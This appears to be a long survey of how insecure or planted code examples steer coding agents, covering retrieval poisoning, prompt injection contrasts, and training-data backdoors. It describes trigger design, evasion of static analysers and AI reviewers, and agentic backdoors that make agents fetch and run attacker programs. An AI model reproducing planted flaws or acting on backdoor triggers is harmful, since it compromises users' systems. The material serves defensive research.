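# Poisoned technical advice: how bad reference material steers coding agents without giving an order

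## What poisoned technical advice is and how it differs from prompt injection

Poisoned technical advice is programming reference material, such as a documentation page, a code example or a forum answer, that looks like ordinary guidance but leads to insecure or attacker-chosen results. It matters most for coding agents, which are AI systems that read files and web pages, write code and run commands to finish a programming task. Human programmers have long copied bad examples, but an agent looks up the advice, writes the code and installs whatever the code needs, often without anyone watching.

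A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces the text, and a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, permissions and standing prompts. Both affect security. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that the same model could catch a bad package in one harness and install it in another.

The context window holds everything the model works from at a given moment. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is everything the harness has fetched, including documents, web pages, and tool output. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d purely as data. But all three reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any of those tokens can influence its next action. Some influence from d is necessary, because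 without it the agent could not use documentation.

Retrieval is meant to fill d with useful material. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes how this works in retrieval-augmented code generation. A retriever searches a collection of snippets, documentation and patches for entries that match the request, and a second program may re-rank them. The model then writes its code with the top few entries in its context. Developers often build such collections from public repositories and datasets and assume the contents are benign.

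Agents also install software from package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, which are public collections of packages that anyone can install by name. A Python package can run its author's code during installation, with the permissions of whoever ran the command. A wrong package name can therefore cause damage before the program that needed the package runs.

### A download function with nothing wrong in the text

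Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that lets visitors to a website download a file by name. The agent searches and finds a tutorial whose sample code takes the name from the web address, appends it to a folder path, opens the file and sends it back. The code works, but it never checks that the resulting path stays inside the folder, so a visitor can fetch other files from the server by supplying a specially crafted name. Security specialists call this flaw path traversal, and it has its own number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring types of software flaw, known as weakness classes. The agent adapts the sample, tries it on an ordinary file and reports success.

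Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) give a real pair of such programs in *Security of LLM-generated Code*. They asked seven AI tools for, among other things, a function that serves an image by name. Google's Gemini returned the unrestricted version, and IBM's watsonx used a library function that restricts access to a given directory. Nobody had shown either tool a bad tutorial. The insecure version is common, so it raises no suspicion on a web page, and a weakness in an agent's output does not prove that a page put it there. An attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the output contains what the attacker wanted, is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same tasks with clean material.

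Prompt injection, by contrast, is text placed in material a model reads in order to give the model orders. Damianakis and Psounis define it by three conditions: an attacker's text enters the user's message or the data, its construction leads the model to treat it as a high-authority instruction, and the response then violates the system prompt or the user's original intent. The tutorial meets the first and third conditions, at least if someone planted it, because the text sits in d and the user did not want a leaky server. It does not meet the second, because the model took its order from the user and used the tutorial only for how to carry it out.

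This is why a filter that looks for commands finds nothing wrong. The detector in *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) first extracts every instruction from the text, then decides whether each one violates the system prompt. Given the tutorial, the first stage would extract nothing, or perhaps a remark about creating the folder beforehand. The second stage would correctly find no conflict. The sample is dangerous because it leaves out a check, so there is no text for the detector to flag.

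Defences that watch the agent's actions do not help much either, because the agent wrote a function into a file, which it had permission to do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking which tools an agent calls, and in what order, cannot establish that the content is correct. Damianakis and Psounis distil from AI companies' own documents the rule that web pages and retrieved documents have no authority over the model. This rule has a similar gap, because it covers who may give orders but not whose facts to rely on.

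Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, describes the general form of the problem. He classifies attacks by whether they come from the user or from outside material, and by whether they use instructions or data. He argues that earlier research had not studied one combination, false data from outside. His example is a pair of airline-ticket adverts that quote the same price. One orders the reader to ignore cheaper competitors, while the other promises to refund most of the price later. The second contains no order, and whether it is an attack depends on whether the seller is lying, which the text alone doesn't show. In his test of 19 models on 60 invented scenarios, agents without protection passed the suspect document on to the user in 61.7 to 98.3% of cases. His reasoning applies reasonably well to today's coding agents, but the figures should not be applied to them, because he tested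 2025 models on summarising rather than programming.

Poisoned code examples can also steer agents because language models continue patterns they find in their context and coding agents treat documentation as an authoritative reference, according to Qu and colleagues in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026). They found that poisoned examples got past strong defences that stopped explicit orders.

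### Border cases

A README, the introductory file of a software project, usually contains a line with the command that installs what the project needs. That line is grammatically an imperative, but it addresses anyone who wants to use the project, and the agent acts on it because the user asked for a working setup. Chang and colleagues make the same point with a document that contains a request to send a report to some address. The request is content to summarise if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

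OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of how the company's models should behave, takes a similar approach. It treats instructions inside tool outputs as information by default. But a user who asks a coding assistant to implement a feature implicitly delegates some authority to the project's README, relevant code comments and AGENTS file, which holds notes for coding agents. On this reading, the authority behind the install line belongs to the user. The README supplies the claim that the project needs this package from this source, and it is poisoned advice when that claim is false.

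Rewording helps in doubtful cases. Turn the install line into a plain statement that the project depends on a certain package, and an agent setting up the project would install the same thing. Now take a sentence that orders the agent to email an invoice to a stranger. As a description of what some agents do, it gives nobody a reason to send anything. (The test is rough. A good enough lie can supply a reason, as the refund promise does.)

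A sentence telling the AI to edit its own configuration, memory or permissions is an instruction, so it falls outside poisoned technical advice even if it sits two lines below a valid install command. The user asked for a working project and did not ask to change the agent. Chang and colleagues treat such changes to an agent's lasting state as a troublesome category of prompt injection, because a stored rule can come back in later sessions looking like trusted guidance.

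AGENTS files are harder to classify because they are meant to give the agent instructions, so each passage has to be judged separately. An order that someone smuggles into an AGENTS file is prompt injection through a trusted source, while a faulty code sample in the same file is bad advice.

Published usage is looser than this. Bagmar and Saraf separate their work on package installation from earlier research on prompt injection, but they also say that altering setup lines in documentation, with no other change, resembles instruction injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which suggests that many texts will mix a false story with a request. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted a reader's objection that an exploit against a coding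 agent was not classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed a malicious instruction. He called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

### Planted, outdated and innocently insecure

The unsafe tutorial could have originated in three different ways. One is that somebody planted it. For their experiments, Gadey and colleagues built examples of planted code that does the requested job but contains a weakness they chose, with comments that falsely present the code as safe. In most of their tests without defenses, the weakness reappeared in the model's output.

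The tutorial may also be outdated. Advice can be sound when its author publishes it and become wrong later, or the author can correct it while copies elsewhere stay the same. In a dissertation, Jallow compared revised snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow with the code in more than 11,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found thousands of outdated copies.

The remaining possibility is that the author just didn't think about security, or left the check out to keep the sample short.

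An agent can receive exactly the same text whether the advice is outdated, insecure by mistake, or deliberately planted. The cases differ in provenance, which is the record of who published the text, where, and whether anyone has changed it since. The definition of poisoned technical advice therefore leaves out intent, so it is broader than Schlichtkrull's "attack by content", which requires an attacker. Intent still matters when choosing a remedy. Outdated advice usually has a newer version somewhere, so dates and version numbers help. Insecure advice written in good faith is too widespread for blocking individual authors to achieve much. Only people who plant bad advice deliberately will study a defence and write advice that gets past it.

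### The human precedent

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) studied how careless advice affects human programmers when no attacker is involved, in work first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They surveyed 295 Android app developers, then brought 54 people, mostly students, into a laboratory. Each participant got four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes per task, and each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. The introduction given to participants did not mention security. The researchers varied only where participants could look things up, and had confirmed beforehand that every source contained a secure answer.

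| Permitted source | Working solutions | Of these, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 (67% of tasks) | 18 (51.4%) |
| Two books only | 37 (66% of tasks) | 27 (73.0%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (65.5%) |
| Official documentation only | 21 (40% of tasks) | 18 (85.7%) |

The Stack Overflow group and the official-documentation group were about the same size, and each produced 18 secure working solutions. The Stack Overflow group produced more working solutions overall only because it also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with 3 from the documentation group. At least in these totals, easy advice mostly led to insecure solutions for tasks that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

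Participants who were free to choose their sources generally read the official pages first, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Some did so knowing it was unwise, including one who called the snippet "a very bad idea." Acar and colleagues examined the forum threads that participants had opened. Of the 41 threads on the right topic, 20 contained working code. In 10 of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only 3 of the 10 discussed the security implications. The sample is small and most participants were not professionals, but the 14 who were did no better on security than the rest.

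### Where the advice enters

An agent's model can learn the faulty download function during training, since the public code it trains on includes insecure code. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in that training data, often so that a particular context, called a trigger, makes the model give the attacker's chosen suggestion. If the model learned the function in training, the context window contains no bad tutorial for a filter to detect.

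Later entry points do leave a text behind. With web search, a page or package listing has to appear among the results and look like the best choice. A document in a retrieval collection has to closely resemble the request. Gadey and colleagues note that a path-traversal sample taken from an archive-unpacking function may never be retrieved when someone asks for a log-file download. Shared documentation and skills (bundles of guidance that a coding agent loads for a type of task) start with an advantage, because somebody has already chosen to install them.

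Setup files come last in the chain, and bad advice in them takes effect fastest. When an agent takes a package name from a README, it installs the package, and any hostile code inside runs before anyone can review it. If the agent takes a function from a tutorial instead, a colleague or a scanner can still inspect the resulting code before release.

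## Insecure examples planted in training data

Developers train a code model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of files. They adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not favour safe code. If the files usually continue with an unsafe option at a certain point, the model learns to give that option a high probability there, whether an attacker planted the examples or thousands of careless programmers wrote them.

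A programmer who uses the common cipher AES in Python has to choose a mode, which determines how the cipher handles messages longer than one block. ECB mode encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an outsider can see patterns in the secret text. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) examined what a code completion model would suggest at this point in a real program. The model assigned a probability of 91.7% to CBC, a safer mode, and 3.8% to ECB. After they poisoned the model, it assigned 100% to ECB.

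The attacker cannot see or edit what the programmer types, so the trigger has to be something the programmer will write anyway, such as the call to the cipher. Poisoned files repeatedly pair that code with the unsafe choice until the model associates the two. The model's other suggestions stay about as good as before, so ordinary quality tests don't reveal the change.

### The first attacks on code completion

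Schuster and colleagues trained two completion models on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor, and the other used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Besides ECB, they tried to make the models suggest SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections, and very few rounds for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes passwords quicker to guess. The SSLv3 case is nasty because Python's name for it differs by one character from that of a safe and very common option.

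The paper tests two ways of delivering the poison. In data poisoning, the attacker adds files to public repositories that the model's developers collect. In model poisoning, the attacker has access to the model itself and trains it further on bad files, a step known as fine-tuning. Model poisoning produced the paper's headline result, raising the model's confidence in the insecure option from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. Data poisoning had weaker and less consistent effects, as the figures for attacks on all users show.

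| Model and insecure option | Confidence before | After model poisoning | After data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 7.8% | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 21.4% | 91.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2, too few password rounds | 8.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 87.6% | 36.9% |

A modest rise in a model's confidence can change its top suggestion. Data poisoning raised GPT-2's confidence in a low round count to only 24.5%, but this made the insecure number the top suggestion in 77.4% of test files, up from 0.6%, presumably because many other numbers split the remaining probability. Pythia, however, almost never offered ECB as its top suggestion, regardless of the poisoning method.

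All of those attacks were general, meaning that anyone who wrote the triggering line would get the bad suggestion. Schuster and colleagues also introduced targeted attacks, which affect only the files of one company, project or developer. Such files often share some recurring text, like a copyright line or the name of an internal module, and the trigger then consists of that text plus the security-relevant call. In three case studies on real projects, model poisoning turned the insecure option from one that was never the top suggestion into one that always was. (Two of those projects already misused encryption in other ways, as a reviewer of the paper noticed.)

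Targeting makes an attack hard for anyone but the victim to discover. In a larger test with model poisoning, GPT-2's confidence in ECB rose from 8.4% to 73.1% in the targeted projects and fell from 7.7% to 0.3% everywhere else, which made the model safer for other users. Data poisoning was usually less precise. With the same model and flaw, confidence rose to 48.7% in the targeted projects but also to 32.0% in the others. An attacker who can only plant files therefore risks giving bad suggestions to many people outside the target, some of whom may notice.

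### Why scanning the training files is not enough

Developers could screen the training files with a static analyser, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, and drop every file it flags. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, confirmed that this works against openly insecure examples like those of 2020. In the case they checked, one existing rule of a common analyser found every poisoned file. They then built two kinds of disguised poison to get past such filters.

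The researchers tested these attacks on models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, using four weaknesses. When 0.2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned without disguise, the smaller model produced at least one insecure completion in ten attempts for 41.9% of relevant prompts. One disguised version reached 41.3%. The more heavily disguised version was harder for the model to learn but still reached 20.4%.

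A developer could still scan the code that the model suggests. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed to evade that check too. Its training files and the resulting suggestions got past static analysers, and past GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 used as reviewers. Both papers support the conclusion that a collection of training files can pass a scan for known bad code and still teach a model to write bad code. CodeBreaker would probably be less successful against current AI reviewers, which are far better at finding flaws than GPT-4 was.

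In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested how effective disguised poison is across different flaws. They fine-tuned three sizes of the code model CodeGen with 2% poisoned data and tested seven weaknesses, including path traversal, the flaw in the unsafe download function. For six of them, they used a new, more flexible attack. The table gives the share of completions with the intended flaw, first without the trigger and then with it.

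| Weakness | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| ECB encryption | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Missing certificate check | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Too few password-hashing rounds | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

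Even a simpler version of the attack failed on the seventh weakness, SQL injection, so a single success rate for poisoning in general means little. Rubel and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how common the relevant library is in the training data and on what kind of change the flaw requires. Model size also affected the outcome, but not in a consistent direction.

For ECB, the trigger did not increase insecure completions from the largest model. With the trigger, 41% of prompts led to at least one insecure completion in ten tries, compared with 45% without it. The 41% would look like a fairly successful attack without that comparison.

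Something similar happened on the smallest model when Rubel and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the data, using the simpler attack. At least one of ten completions contained the path traversal flaw for 35% of prompts with the trigger and 36% without it. After training on clean data, the figures were 15% and 18%. The attack failed to target prompts with the trigger, but it roughly doubled the share of prompts that drew an insecure suggestion, both with and without the trigger. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one small model and 120 prompts. Still, this is probably the closest of these results to the case of careless or outdated code, which has no deliberate trigger.

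The static analyser found none of the planted flaws. A method that detects unusual activity inside the model did better. Against most of the attacks, it let developers remove 80% of the poisoned samples by discarding about 3% of all training data. Schuster and colleagues had found the same method nearly useless in 2020, because it flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files. The most effective defence was fine-pruning, which switches off the least active parts of the network and then trains it again on clean data. It cut the path traversal rate from 66% to 12% in one test and from 64% to 7% in another. But it needs a large collection of code already known to be clean, and developers who had one could have trained on it from the start.

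### Whether programmers notice

Most of this work assumes that the programmer accepts the suggestion. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity. Ten used a tool that wrote whole snippets on request, ten used one that completed the code they were typing, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools took their suggestions from a poisoned CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters. The triggers were terms that anyone doing the tasks would naturally use, and the researchers did not tell the developers about the poisoning.

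Each participant had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database, and look up an internet address with a system command. The figure in brackets in the table is the share of participants whose flaw came from a poisoned suggestion they accepted.

| Flaw in the submitted code | Snippet tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
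| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

People who used the snippet tool mostly skimmed the code, ran it, and submitted it if the output looked right. Most users of the completion tool began by searching the web, and when they pasted a complete example, the tool had no chance to suggest anything. This, rather than greater care, is why they were better protected. One user had already chosen a secure mode but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error.

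Security experts did no better overall. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key, while two of the twelve other developers did. In interviews afterwards, most of the experts knew about these kinds of flaw but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work. One said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

In the group without AI tools, four people found the same web page, whose sample code used a random key and a secure mode, and their programs were secure in both respects. Eight avoided command injection without thinking about it, because the function they used is safe by default. But nine of the ten wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, and the tenth said they had written the secure version by accident. Poisoning can hardly have made results on the database task worse, since almost everyone got it wrong even without AI tools.

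No group in the study used an unpoisoned AI tool, so the study cannot separate the effect of the poison from the effect of having an assistant that writes the code. A clean CodeGen might well have suggested fixed keys too. The tasks were also artificial and the groups small. Still, Oh and colleagues show that professionals under time pressure often accept a working but insecure snippet. An agent that tests only whether its code runs would miss the same flaws, and no person would be there to skim the code.

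### How many poisoned documents it takes

The experiments so far poisoned the relatively small collections of code used for fine-tuning or for training small models. Large language models are first pretrained on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that collection, the attack would become less practical with every new generation of models. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens.

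Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were given more training text, as is normal, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the behaviour, but 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

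The model produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow requests. They saw the same dependence on the number of examples when they taught a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests, so the pattern is not limited to gibberish. However, none of these tests involved insecure code, such as a working function with one check missing.

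Two further limits matter for coding agents. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching behaviour. The team also did not test whether anything planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They suggested future work on agents that take harmful actions in particular contexts.

### From completion models to agents

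A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Then, using only clean data, they trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands in a terminal. This training had three stages: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server.

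The planted behavior persisted through all three stages. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. These figures count a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on any single attempt was lower. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on capability tests.

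A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, triggered the command for only 10.5% of prompts. File paths containing a certain company's name triggered it for 92.7%, and users supplied those paths in their own requests. The agent also reacted to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. An attacker who uses file paths as the trigger needs no access to the victim after training.

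The form of the poison also mattered. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command hardly worked, at 3.2%, while ordinary technical prose that presented the association as a fact produced the 92.7% result. Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a response that later training easily overwrites, whereas the prose gives the model something like a belief, which clean training never corrects. If they are right, the effects of documentation-style text may last longer than those of the bad code samples used in the earlier experiments.

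In Hu and colleagues' corpus, a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When they cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent still produced the command, but for only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker, rare-string trigger, and they did not try the ordinary trigger at that level. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends a good deal on the behaviour being planted, so 250 is not a reliable estimate for agents.

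The attack seems to work better on larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. Rubel and colleagues found no such trend, but they fine-tuned existing models to write flawed code, which is a different task. Frontier models are orders of magnitude larger than anything in either study, and their developers filter and weight training data in ways that outsiders can't reproduce.

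Poisoned text also has to get into the training data. Developers collect web pages automatically, then discard duplicates, spam and low-quality text, so much of what an attacker plants may be lost. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public discussion areas, where anybody can add text to a page that someone else owns. They developed a method for estimating how much planted content would survive collection and filtering, and concluded that poisoning training data this way is feasible. Earlier studies had mostly looked at established sources such as Wikipedia, which make up a small part of a web-scale collection.

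Researchers have also begun to test tampered models in the harnesses that programmers use. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes attacks on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The attack is carried out through fine-tuning, so it is more relevant to teams that download or adapt an open model than to those that use a large provider's model. The paper sets a demanding test for stealth, in which the tampered model has to perform about as well as its clean counterpart on long software-engineering tasks.

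These results don't show whether planted pretraining text can make a modern agent write subtly insecure code. Hu and colleagues used one fixed command and say they did not test flaws tailored to each codebase. Such flaws could be harder to plant, because there is no single string for the model to memorise, and in the Karlsruhe results individual weaknesses behaved very differently even in small models. They could also be easier to plant, because clean models never produced the download command but already omit the path check some of the time, so the poison would only have to make an existing mistake more frequent. Later training might not remove the flaw, because a download function without the path check passes any test that verifies only that the file arrives.

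## Vulnerable code examples in the material an agent retrieves

An attacker can plant a vulnerable code example in a collection that coding tools search while they work. The example can then influence any model that uses the collection, even one trained on clean data, the first time a search returns it. But it stays in the collection, where someone can find and delete it, and it does nothing unless the search picks it from thousands of alternatives.

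### From request to finished code

Take the developer who wants visitors to download a file by name, and suppose the company's assistant uses retrieval-augmented code generation. Most modern retrievers turn the request and every stored snippet into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever collects the snippets whose embeddings are closest to the request's. A re-ranker then scores each candidate together with the request and keeps the top few for the prompt. Gadey and colleagues express the last step, in which the model writes its answer, as

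y = LLM(q, E)

where q is the request, E is the set of retrieved examples and y is the resulting code.

Both ranking stages measure relevance but not security. A download function without a path check is just as relevant to the request as one with the check, so it is just as likely to be included in E.

An attack has to get past two hurdles. The bad example, p, must be in E, and the model must then reproduce its weakness. The probability of success is therefore a product:

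P(success) = P(p is in E) × P(y has the weakness, given that p is in E)

The first factor depends on the search method, the contents of the collection and how closely the example fits the request. The second depends on the model and the type of weakness. Testing requests that match the planted examples can bring the first factor close to 1. The second factor includes weaknesses that the model would have produced anyway, so it also needs to be compared with the unpoisoned baseline.

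This section covers examples whose code is itself unsafe. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) made small open models write vulnerable code by putting specially optimised text inside otherwise correct answers. This differs from bad advice because a programmer who followed those answers would have been safe.

### One bad example among 12,053 functions

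*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when vulnerable code gets into a retrieval collection. The experiments used 12,053 functions from real C, C++, Java and Python projects, each with a vulnerable version and a later fix. The clean collection contained only the fixed versions, and each request was a plain-language description of one function.

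In the first scenario, the attacker knows the request and adds the vulnerable functions that match it best. The researchers tested four models with two retrievers. JINA compares embeddings, and BM25 ranks snippets by the words they share with the request. The table shows the share of outputs that contained a vulnerability when the model received one retrieved example.

| Model | JINA, clean | JINA, one planted | BM25, clean | BM25, one planted |
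|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama-3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| Code Llama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

The paper's headline figure is that 48% of Code Llama's outputs were vulnerable with the planted function in the collection. With a clean collection, 29% were vulnerable, so the increase was 19 percentage points. The increase for the other models with JINA was 16 to 19 points.

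JINA retrieved the vulnerable function for 38% of requests, which allows a rough estimate of the second factor. If Code Llama kept its clean rate of 29% on the other 62% of requests, those account for 18 of the 48 percentage points. The remaining 30 would come from the requests that retrieved the vulnerable function, so about 79% of those outputs were vulnerable. The same calculation gives about 68% for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama-3. On this estimate, models usually wrote vulnerable code when given a vulnerable example, and the overall rate stayed below half because the search more often returned something else.

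BM25 retrieved the vulnerable function for only 5% of requests, but it also ranked the matching function first for only 14%, compared with 79% for JINA. The resulting code was far less similar to the correct solution. BM25 seemed safer because it generally failed to find relevant code, which would be a poor reason to choose it.

With nine planted functions, BM25 retrieved a vulnerable one for 7% of requests, yet Llama-3's rate of vulnerable output rose by 11 points, from 22% to 33%. Retrieval can explain at most 7 of those 11 points, even if every vulnerable example turned a safe answer into a vulnerable one. Classification errors may explain part of the rest. Another language model classified the outputs, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, its accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. Differences of a few points in this study therefore mean little, though the large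 increases with JINA are harder to dismiss.

### When the attacker has to guess the request

In the second scenario, the attacker doesn't know what developers will ask, so they add vulnerable code for common kinds of task. This takes far more material. When the planted code equalled 20% of the original collection, or about 2,400 functions, JINA retrieved a vulnerable example for 9% of requests. The rate of vulnerable output rose from 29% to 36% for Code Llama and from 26% to 32% for GPT-4o.

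The attacker had to plant 9,642 functions to reach 35% of requests this way, whereas a single function reached 38% when the attacker knew the request. Lin and colleagues conclude that keeping developers' intentions private makes poisoning harder to carry out and easier to detect. Privacy probably helps less with routine work, because anyone can guess that web developers will ask for file downloads, login pages and database searches.

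### Number of examples, similarity and language

For a known request, the first planted function caused most of the damage. Increasing the number from one to nine raised the rates with JINA by another 3 to 6 points, depending on the model.

Giving the model three retrieved examples instead of one made little difference. With five planted functions and JINA, the average rate across the four models rose from 46% to 49%, compared with a clean average of about 25% with one example. There was no clean run with three examples, so longer prompts could explain part of the small increase. Still, the result suggests that one or two good examples in the context would not cancel out a bad one.

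Similarity had a clearer association with vulnerable output. Among requests that attackers knew, 28% of outputs were vulnerable when the retrieved code was least similar to the request, and 53% when it was most similar. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model copies more closely from an example that fits the task. But 42% of the most similar code was itself vulnerable, compared with 8% of the least similar, because the attacker had chosen it to match. The figures therefore mix the effect of similarity with the effect of retrieving vulnerable code more often, and there is no clean rate for each level of similarity to help separate them.

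The rate of vulnerable output also varied by type of weakness. When the attacker knew the request and a vulnerable example reached the model, the average rate was 69% for path traversal (the flaw in the unsafe download function), 79% for cross-site request forgery (which lets one website misuse a visitor's login on another), and 36% for accepting dangerous file uploads. There is no clean baseline for each weakness either.

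The evidence that programming language matters is weak. Lin and colleagues found that models produced the most vulnerable code in C++ and describe Java as more resistant. With JINA and known requests, however, the averages for all four languages fell between 45% and 47%. With BM25 they ranged from 30% for C to 42% for C++, but only 510 of the 12,053 functions were in C++, and the clean rates may have differed just as much.

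### Examples written for a particular request

Unlike Lin and colleagues, who used existing vulnerable code, Gadey and colleagues prepared vulnerable examples for particular tasks. They added 85 examples in Java and C, covering ten weakness classes, to a collection of 12,053 fixed functions, so the planted examples made up about 0.7% of the combined collection. Each of the 85 test requests had one planted example made for the same task, and the model received the top three search results.

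All 85 examples ranked in the top three results for their requests. The table shows how many of the 85 outputs contained the chosen weakness, first without a defence and then with CodeGuarder, which adds security guidance to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 (0.80) | 34 (0.40) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 (0.93) | 60 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 (0.80) | 51 (0.60) |

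Gadey and colleagues ran an unpoisoned comparison only for Code Llama. When they replaced the planted examples with secure counterparts, 25 of the 85 outputs (0.29) still had the weakness in question. Planting the examples therefore added 54 vulnerable outputs, a large effect.

The baseline varied widely by weakness. For path traversal, Code Llama wrote vulnerable code for all ten requests with the planted examples and for five of ten with secure ones. For poor input validation in C, the counts were ten and zero. For unsafe loading of stored objects, they were five and three, so the planted examples made little difference. With only five or ten requests per class, these counts support only a rough ranking.

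The false safety comments in the planted code contributed little to the attack, which succeeded on Code Llama in 79 of 85 cases with them and 77 without them. Code Llama was evidently following the code itself, so a defence that looked only for misleading comments would have missed nearly all of the effect.

These results also depend on which language model judges the outputs. When Gadey and colleagues had a second, smaller model judge the same Qwen outputs, the measured success rate rose from 0.80 to 1.00 without the defence and from 0.40 to 0.61 with it. Their main results use the stricter judge, but the two judges differ by about 20 percentage points, so it is unwise to rank the three models by small differences.

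### What CodeGuarder adds to the prompt

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGuarder, which adds security guidance to the prompt next to the ordinary code examples. It comes from largely the same team as the study of the 12,053 functions. The guidance is drawn from a second collection, built from past vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each entry describes what the affected code was for, why it was vulnerable and how the developers repaired it. When a request arrives, a language model splits it into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory or copying a string. CodeGuarder looks up relevant entries for each task and includes only those for the five riskiest tasks, judged by how often models make the associated mistakes.

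This process does not remove bad examples. In Gadey and colleagues' test, 84 of the 85 planted examples still reached the model. CodeGuarder therefore addresses the second factor by giving the model a reason not to copy what it has retrieved.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 1,916 programming tasks and checked the outputs with a rule-based detector of insecure code. The table gives the average share of outputs that the detector classified as secure.

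| State of the collection | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned, requests known | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poisoned, requests unknown | 60.1% | 73.2% |

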